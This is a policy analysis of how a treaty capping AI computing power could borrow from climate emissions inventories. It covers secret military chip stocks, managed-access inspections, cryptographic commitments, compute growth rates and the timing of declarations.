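Military emissions are the closest parallel to secret compute. In the inventory tables, countries can report them under three headings, which cover fuel for stationary uses such as heating a base, fuel for vehicles, ships and aircraft, and the fluorinated gases that armed forces use. But reporting military emissions explicitly is voluntary, according to *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025) by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity. American negotiators won a military exemption from the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, according to The Conversation's *How the world's militaries hide their huge carbon emissions*. The Paris Agreement removed the exemption but left military reporting voluntary.

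The Paris rules also let a country merge figures to protect military information. Fuel for fighter jets might appear under a military heading, be merged into a larger category, or be missing. If the country has merged it, the national total is still right and only the detail is hidden. An outsider usually cannot tell whether the fuel was merged or left out.

Few countries report their military emissions in detail. Of the inventories submitted in 2025, CEOBS rated the military data of only six countries as even "fair" for accessibility. Alexander (2025) writes in *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse* that the three largest military spenders, the United States, China and Russia, submitted incomplete data or none.

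The best recent estimate of the gap in military emissions reported to the UN comes from *Military greenhouse gas emissions reporting* (Parkinson, 2025), a study for Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group. Parkinson compared the UN figures with those that governments publish elsewhere, for instance in defence ministries' annual reports. The UN data included little more than half of the direct military emissions that governments reported elsewhere (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2025).

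Some of this gap may be harmless. Fuel that an army buys at a base abroad generally belongs in the host country's inventory. Fuel merged with other categories is missing from the military headings but still counted in the national total. However, the comparison needs a second published figure, so it cannot measure the gap for governments that publish nothing.

Scientists for Global Responsibility also says that most militaries report less than 10% of their carbon footprint. National inventories include some of the rest under industry, because a military's footprint normally covers the emissions from making its weapons and supplies. Estimates of the global total are also hard to reconcile. Rao and Lavania's *Net-zero was never designed for a world at war* puts the footprint of the world's militaries at 5.5% of global emissions, but gives 551 million tonnes for NATO, China and Russia in 2024,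 which is only about 1% of global emissions. These countries account for most of the world's military spending, so the two estimates probably cover different things.

CEOBS wants governments to make military reporting in national inventories compulsory. A compute treaty would need such a rule from the start, since the states with the most military chips would have the strongest reasons not to report them voluntarily. The treaty could let a state keep its military figure unpublished, but the national total should still include those chips.

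### Why secrecy matters more for compute

If the smelter produces 0.5% of the coal country's emissions and its figure is off by 50%, the national total changes by only 0.25%. Suppose that 40,000 of the invented country's 135,000 declared H100-equivalents belong to its armed forces and intelligence services. If the true number is 60,000, the national total is too low by 20,000, or about 15% of the declared figure. The 40,000 is only an illustration, because there seems to be no reliable public estimate of the military share of any leading country's compute.

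An AI developer may also want to hide the size of its newest cluster from competitors, and combining its figures with those of other companies would often fail to do so. In a country with one large cloud company, for example, anyone who knows the national total knows roughly how much compute that company has.

A leak could also do more damage, because the address of a secret data centre is useful to an attacker for as long as the building stands, while the smelter's production figure loses much of its value within a few years. A reviewer could remember the address even if the rules forbid copying documents.

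In 2003 the UNFCCC secretariat suggested reporting a reviewer's misconduct to the government that had nominated them. If a rival state's intelligence service had recruited the reviewer, this could mean reporting the leak to the government that had ordered it. Under the 2025 rules, a reviewer who breaks the code loses access to further information from the country under review and may face legal consequences, but neither penalty would do much to deter a foreign government.

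### Is a list of chips less sensitive than what they do?

Baker and colleagues think declaring who owns large computing clusters is less sensitive than declaring how their owners use them. A declaration of use would include model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and algorithms, which a competitor could exploit directly, unlike a list of data centres. Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary might use the list to choose military targets, but they answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk.

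This argument is convincing for most large commercial data centres. Their owners often announce them, and they are visible in satellite images, so a declaration would mainly add the number and type of chips.

The argument is less convincing for secret military sites. A country that attacks nuclear bases risks nuclear retaliation, but it might expect a milder response to an attack on a data centre. Data centres are also hard to protect because they need large supplies of power and cooling. Baker and colleagues include cyber and military attacks among possible responses to a serious violation, and note that known locations could help with enforcement. A government might well fear that others would use its declaration to choose targets.

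Knowing who owns a cluster can also reveal what it is used for. A cluster at a base that intercepts foreign communications is probably there to analyse them, and if the number of chips triples in a year, a rival may guess that a new programme has started. The very existence of some intelligence sites is secret.

Some proposals would still require states to declare a lot of detail. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a hypothetical treaty under which states would declare the location, specifications and unique identifier of every leading AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site and to give at least 14 days' notice of chip transfers. States might also have to move their chips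 into fewer sites, which would make the chips easier to inspect but also easier to attack.

A treaty that only caps a state's total compute could require less disclosure. Reviewers would need the total and some way to test it, but they would not need to keep a list of data center addresses.

### Reporting only totals

A state could publish one figure for all its military and intelligence chips, without saying where they are. Climate rules already allow this kind of merging, and reviewers could test the figure without visiting a base. The invented country's stock balance suggested that it had 138,000 H100-equivalents, give or take 11,000. If its civilian data centres report 95,000, with an uncertainty of 7%, then the secret stock is:

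$$138{,}000 - 95{,}000 = 43{,}000, \quad \text{give or take } \sqrt{11{,}000^2 + 6{,}650^2} \approx 13{,}000$$

A declared military total of 40,000 would fit, while 20,000 would need an explanation. But anyone else with the same data could do the subtraction, so omitting the military figure from the published declaration would not keep it very secret.

### Cleared reviewers

A state could also show the details only to people it has vetted. Climate review has conflict-of-interest rules and limits access to those who need it, but the reviewed country does not give its reviewers security clearance. If a state could reject any reviewer, it might reject those most likely to notice a false figure. A compute treaty could instead let the state strike five names, without giving reasons, from a list of, say, 20 qualified people.

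Vetting the experts reduces the risk of a leak, but other governments would have to trust the conclusion of people the state had accepted, without seeing the evidence. The team should therefore include at least one expert whom the state's main rivals also trust.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors can enter a sensitive site, but the host can hide things unrelated to the inspection. The best-known rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a "challenge inspection", even at a military base. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals listed in the treaty are present, and ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer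 the suspicion in another way. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2024, so states have had little chance to test these rules in a real dispute.

The same approach would suit a chip count. The host could turn off the screens and cover the labels while inspectors counted the accelerators in racks they chose. The inspectors would not need to see any code or data. Host officials could stay with them throughout the count, as Baker and colleagues say officials have done in nuclear inspections for decades.

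The covers could also hide chips. If the host says that a covered rack contains only communications equipment, inspectors could ask to measure the power it uses. Deciding how much notice to give is more difficult, because the host needs time to put secrets away but could use the same hours to remove servers. The draft superintelligence agreement suggests that inspectors might have to be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. That would limit the delay, but a well-prepared site could still move some chips in that time.

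### Sealed records

A state could also commit itself to a figure without revealing it at once. For each site, it would write a record of the chips and add a long random number. It would then run the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code, and send reviewers only the code. If reviewers later asked to see the record, they could run the same calculation and check whether the code matched, since any change to the record would change the code. The random number would stop a rival from guessing the record by trying every plausible number of chips.

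Suppose a state has 50 secret sites and has falsified the records for five of them. If reviewers open 10 records at random and inspect those sites, the probability that they find at least one false record is:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{45}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} \approx 69\%$$

They would also learn the location of a fifth of the sites. If they drew a new random sample of 10 every year, they would have seen about two-thirds of the sites after five years, so sealing the records would delay disclosure more than prevent it. Opening the records without visiting the sites would reveal just as many locations but prove only that the state had not altered the records since sealing them.

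With another kind of commitment, reviewers can check a total without opening any single record. For a site with $x$ H100-equivalents and a random number $r$, the state would submit:

$$C = g^{x} h^{r} \bmod p$$

Here $g$, $h$ and $p$ are public numbers, chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out $x$ or make one commitment fit two different values of it. ("Mod $p$" means the remainder after dividing by $p$.) When reviewers multiply the commitments for all sites, the exponents add up:

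$$C_1 \times C_2 \times \dots \times C_{50} \equiv g^{x_1 + \dots + x_{50}} \, h^{r_1 + \dots + r_{50}} \pmod p$$

The state then reveals only the two sums, and the reviewers check that they produce the same result. The reviewers can then confirm a total of, say, 40,000 chips without learning how many are at any site. The state would also have to prove that no $x$ was negative, since it could otherwise invent a site with minus 10,000 chips to cancel out real ones.

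Cryptographers have known both techniques for decades, but applying them to a national chip count is only an idea. The techniques would stop a state from giving different figures to different reviewers, or from changing a record after learning which site inspectors would visit, but they could not show that the original figures were true.

### Measuring the amount but not the work

Power meter readings can put an upper limit on the number of chips a site is running without showing what the chips are doing. CoreWeave's figures for 2024 give 1,440 watts per chip, so a site that never uses more than 14.4 megawatts cannot be running more than 10,000 such chips. This limit would not cover chips that were switched off, and newer chips may do more work with the same power, so inspectors would still need to count the chips and identify their types.

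A monthly maximum reading reveals little about what the chips were doing, but readings every second might show whether they were training a model or answering users. Baker and colleagues propose measuring power, temperature and electromagnetic signals to detect undeclared work, which requires fairly detailed data. To reassure the host, both sides could agree on a simple sensor design, and the host could scan the sensors, take apart a random sample and limit the data they send out. Ordinary power meters exist, but sensors that both sides could trust for this purpose have only been proposed.

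Scher and Thiergart note that a chip answering timed signals might reveal only its general location. Reviewers could then confirm that a military chip was still in the country without learning which base it was at. The method would require new chips or an additional processor attached to existing ones, with better protection against tampering.

If the treaty also restricted training, inspectors could check how fast data can move between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. These chips could send text answers to users but could not efficiently join a large training run. To check the connections, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

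Checks on the work itself are further from being ready. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", computers that the inspecting side supplies and secures while the host controls all communication with the outside. The host could enter secret data, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the cluster. Such a cluster might also compare a secret chip registry with exporters' serial numbers and report only how many chips were missing. Inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that the registered chips were where the state said they were.

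Some chips already have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let an agreed test run on private data without exposing it. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities, found in 2024, in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and expect most of the technical methods they examine to take years to develop.

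They also point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an early treaty would have to rely mainly on managed access. If a state refused to let anyone into its military sites, reviewers applying a fixed cap could count its secret stock at the top of their range, which is 56,000 H100-equivalents for the invented country. If the true figure were 40,000, the country would lose 16,000 H100-equivalents of room under the cap, which it could recover by letting inspectors count the chips. This pressure would be weaker on a state that made its own chips, because reviewers would have no exporter's records to compare with its declaration.

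## Can a yearly review keep up with fast-growing compute?

A yearly review on the climate timetable would be too slow to enforce a cap on compute, unless states also reported new figures several times a year. The inventories due on 15 April 2026 covered emissions up to 31 December 2024, so the latest data were 15.5 months old at the deadline. This delay hardly matters for emissions. UNFCCC reports that the Annex I total, without land use, fell by 0.5% between 2023 and 2024, and at that rate it would change by less than 1% in 15.5 months.

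If a country's stock of chips grows by a factor $g$ each year, then after $m$ months it is larger by a factor of:

$$g^{m/12}$$

According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If 135,000 H100-equivalents were the invented country's correct total for the end of 2024, and its capacity grew at that rate, it would have about 464,000 by the April 2026 deadline, 3.4 times as many after 15.5 months. After a 20-week review that autumn, the experts' report would appear in February 2027, when the country would have about a million.

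### Which growth rate applies?

Published growth rates vary because they cover different hardware and different periods:

| What grew | Growth per year | Growth in 15.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all Nvidia AI chips, since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
| World AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 3.4-fold |
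| World AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Largest single AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 4.6-fold |

The lowest rate is an older Epoch AI estimate for one company's chips. The rate for supercomputers comes from Epoch AI's finding that their performance doubled every nine months. A treaty would need a growth rate for the whole stock. Epoch AI puts that rate at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023.

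Sales have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but a stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while after sales growth slows. Suppose a country had 1,000 chips at the end of 2022, bought 6,000 in 2023, and then bought 2.5 times as many each year as the year before. Its stock would grow 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. The world's stock seems to have followed a similar path, so 2.6 is the best rate to use for now.

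A single country's stock of compute can grow much faster than the world's. According to Epoch AI's records of the largest AI data centres, Colossus 1, a site in Tennessee, grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. An expansion of that size in the invented country would have added compute equal to almost three-quarters of its declared stock in under six months.

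Growth may slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of this in recent sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in quantity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030 if investment continues. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, but in the meantime a leading company can keep expanding by taking a larger share of the chips already being made, and a determined government could do the same.

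An effective cap would slow compute growth, so honest states' declarations would stay accurate for longer. But reviewers also have to catch a state that ignores the cap, and that state's compute would grow as fast as its suppliers could deliver.

### How long does it take to change the methods?

The methods for counting emissions have changed even more slowly than the figures arrive:

| Year | What happened |
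|---|---|
| 1996 | IPCC revises its first Guidelines |
| 2006 | IPCC publishes a new edition |
| 2013 | Governments make the 2006 edition compulsory for industrialised countries |
| 2015 | First inventories under that decision fall due |
| 2016 | IPCC starts work on an update |
| 2019 | IPCC adopts the update, known as the 2019 Refinement |
| 2024 | First Paris reports fall due, and developing countries must use the 2006 edition |

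The 2006 edition therefore became compulsory for industrialised countries after nine years and for the rest after 18. Until the Paris rules applied, developing countries were supposed to use the 1996 edition, though the IPCC notes that some had already moved to the 2006 one.

As far as the public record shows, countries still do not have to use the 2019 Refinement, which supplements the 2006 IPCC guidelines but does not replace them (Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement, *IPCC Releases Update to Its 2006 Guidelines for National GHG Inventories*). The IPCC body that proposed the Refinement wanted it "as early as possible" so that countries could work with up-to-date science. In 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement had decided that a later version would become compulsory only once they agreed on it (IPCC, 2019). UNFCCC's *Draft CMA decision on methodological issues under the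 Paris Agreement* (2021) says only that countries may use the Refinement "on a voluntary basis". The question was not on the agenda when governments' technical advisory body met in June 2026 (UNFCCC, *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice*, 2026). The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Should I use the new IPCC GHG Inventory Guidelines?* nevertheless advises compilers to use the Refinement because it is technically better.

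Some of this delay is justified. Experts review each draft of the Guidelines, and then governments and experts review it again. Governments also decide together when an edition becomes binding, so that their inventories stay comparable. Delay matters less for a source like coal, because the chemistry of burning it does not change.

If a table of chip ratings took nine years to become binding, as the 2006 Guidelines did, most of the computing power in use by then would come from chips it did not list. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI found that one newer model, the B300, already made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling. About four years after their launch, older generations usually account for less than half of the computing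 power of all the AI chips Nvidia has sold.

### What goes out of date?

Default ratings of compute per chip go out of date first. Broadcom's TPU shipments averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 2.1 the quarter before. Few default emission factors change that much in a decade. A government that applied the second-quarter average to the third-quarter shipments would have understated their compute by about 17%.

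The list of covered chips also needs updating, because it becomes incomplete whenever a company launches a new model. After the United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20, official exports of Nvidia chips to China paused. Within a year, Huawei had become China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI. A list that named only Nvidia's models would have missed Huawei's chips. A performance threshold lasts longer than a list of models, but designers can build chips that fall just below it.

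A threshold can also become outdated even if every declaration is accurate, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, warms the climate about as much whether it comes from an old power station or a new one. If the computing power needed for a given task halved every year, a country that stayed at a cap of 120,000 H100-equivalents could, after three years, do what would have taken 960,000 at the start. The real rate is hard to measure. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but cheaper hardware explains part of that.

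Governments could lower the threshold to compensate, but this would make the treaty harder to enforce. More companies and universities would have enough chips to break it, and inspectors would have to find smaller hidden sites. However, Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory would still work.

Old figures can also put states in the wrong order. Suppose one state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its stock every year, while another has 60,000 and quadruples its stock every year. The second overtakes the first after about nine months. If the declared figures were 15.5 months old when they arrived, the second state would by then have almost 50% more compute than the first but would still rank behind it in the declarations. If votes depended on declared compute, the first state would wrongly get more votes.

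### More frequent declarations

Most of the delay in climate reporting comes from collecting and processing statistics on fuel, farms and forests. Chip owners should be able to report sooner, since they need to know what they have in order to run or rent it. The next table assumes growth of 2.6-fold a year and compares the climate timetable with three faster ones:

| Timetable | Age of the figure on arrival | Age just before the next one | Actual stock by then, relative to the figure |
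|---|---|---|---|
| Climate timetable | 15.5 months | 27.5 months | 8.9 times |
| Yearly, due after 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 15.5 months | 3.4 times |
| Quarterly, due after 45 days | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.4 times |
| Monthly, due after 15 days | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 times |

Quarterly declarations solve most of the problem. Monthly ones would be better but would leave little time to correct mistakes. How often a state needs to report also depends on how close it is to its cap. At this growth rate, a state at half its cap would reach it in just under nine months, and a state at 80% in less than three. States well below their caps could report yearly and switch to quarterly declarations once they passed, say, a third of the cap.

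The main drawback of quarterly checks is the extra work. If each round of automatic checks flagged as many issues as the climate secretariat's did in 2025, four rounds a year would give each government about 750 findings to explain. Experts also could not hold a full review every quarter, given how far behind the climate reviews have fallen. They could leave the quarterly totals to automatic checks and spend a yearly review on how each country counts its compute, including its registry and customs records. Findings about a country's methods and records would stay useful for longer than a check of any one total.

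Companies' financial quarters end at different times, so Epoch AI has to convert their sales to calendar quarters by assuming that each company's sales are spread evenly over its reporting period. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, this assumption would understate sales in the last month of a quarter by about 7%. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring a count on a fixed date, but a government that knew the date in advance could ship chips to a country outside the treaty and bring them back a week later. The secretariat could instead wait until the quarter had ended and then pick a day from it at random, but operators would then need reliable records for every day.

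### Notice of large purchases

Even with quarterly declarations, a large new cluster could go undeclared for several months. A treaty could therefore require both buyer and seller to report any large order within days. These reports would usually arrive before the chips were running, because orders are placed even before the sale is recorded.

Suppose the invented country declares 135,000 H100-equivalents for 31 December, and a cloud company then orders another 40,000 in February. Other states would know at once that the total might soon reach 175,000. They should not treat the order as a delivery, because buyers cancel orders and governments block shipments. Reviewers would know from the notice what to look for in the next declaration.

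Companies could split an order to stay below the reporting limit, so the limit should apply to the total that a buyer and its subsidiaries order over, say, 90 days. Confidentiality would be a harder problem, because a company's orders reveal how much it plans to expand. The secretariat could withhold the buyer's name and publish only the country and the quantity, but readers could still identify the buyer if the country had only one large cloud company.

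### Who should update the ratings?

Under the 2013 reporting rules, only a decision by governments can change the guidelines. The editorial board of the IPCC's Emission Factor Database is the closest thing to a standing technical panel. It accepts new factors without a conference, but no country has to use them.

A compute treaty would need a panel with more power. Once a company announced a new accelerator, the panel could have 30 days to publish a rating that every state had to use. The treaty should fix the rating formula in advance, so the panel would mostly check specifications and test sample chips.

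Changing the rating of a chip already in use would be riskier. Suppose the panel raised the rating of the invented country's 30,000 newer chips from 2.5 to 2.8 H100-equivalents. The country's total would rise from 135,000 to 144,000, which would breach a cap of 140,000 even if it had bought no more chips. Governments would be reluctant to give the panel that power, and companies would lobby it for low ratings. The panel should be able to rate new chips on its own, but governments should decide on revisions to old ratings, and countries should have time to adapt to them.

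Governments should also keep control of the unit itself. They would have more time for this, because new number formats spread more slowly than new chips. Epoch AI found that earlier formats took three to four years to become widespread. Nvidia's B200 supports a 4-bit format that the H100 lacks, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the B200's speed in that format at 18 quadrillion operations per second. A review of the unit every three years could have caught this change before most of the world's compute depended on the new format.

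### Provisional figures and legal deadlines

Figures reported quickly will contain more mistakes, so states should be able to label them provisional and correct them later. Epoch AI does this too. For one estimate, it extrapolated part of the last quarter's sales from average growth since early 2024 because the companies had not yet reported.

A dishonest government could abuse this by declaring too little each quarter and correcting the figure once nobody was paying attention. Reviewers should therefore keep a record of the corrections. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of eight provisional figures in a row being too low would be about 0.4%. Some honest countries would show the same pattern, though, because companies that file late make the first total too low. Reviewers would have to ask for the dates of the late returns before drawing a conclusion.

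Recalculation works well for trends because a country can correct the whole series, but a correction can't easily undo a legal decision. Suppose a treaty takes effect when members hold 60% of the world's compute, and their share, calculated from the declarations, is 60.5%. A year later, better data show that it was 59.4%. By then some members may have shut down data centres to comply, and nobody could sensibly tell them that the treaty had never been in force.

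The figures behind such a decision therefore have to be final, even if they later prove wrong. The Kyoto Protocol took effect more than seven years after its data were frozen. Over seven years, a stock of compute growing 2.6-fold a year would become about 800 times larger. A compute treaty could set its frozen figures to expire after a year, with new ones replacing them if the treaty had not yet taken effect.

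The choice of date matters even more if each state's cap is a percentage of its opening stock. Moving the date from 31 December to 31 March would raise the cap by 27% for a state growing at the average rate, and by more for one that rushed to buy chips before the new date. Negotiators could prevent such a rush by announcing a date that had already passed. Reviewers would then have to reconstruct the stock from invoices and customs records, because they could no longer count it.
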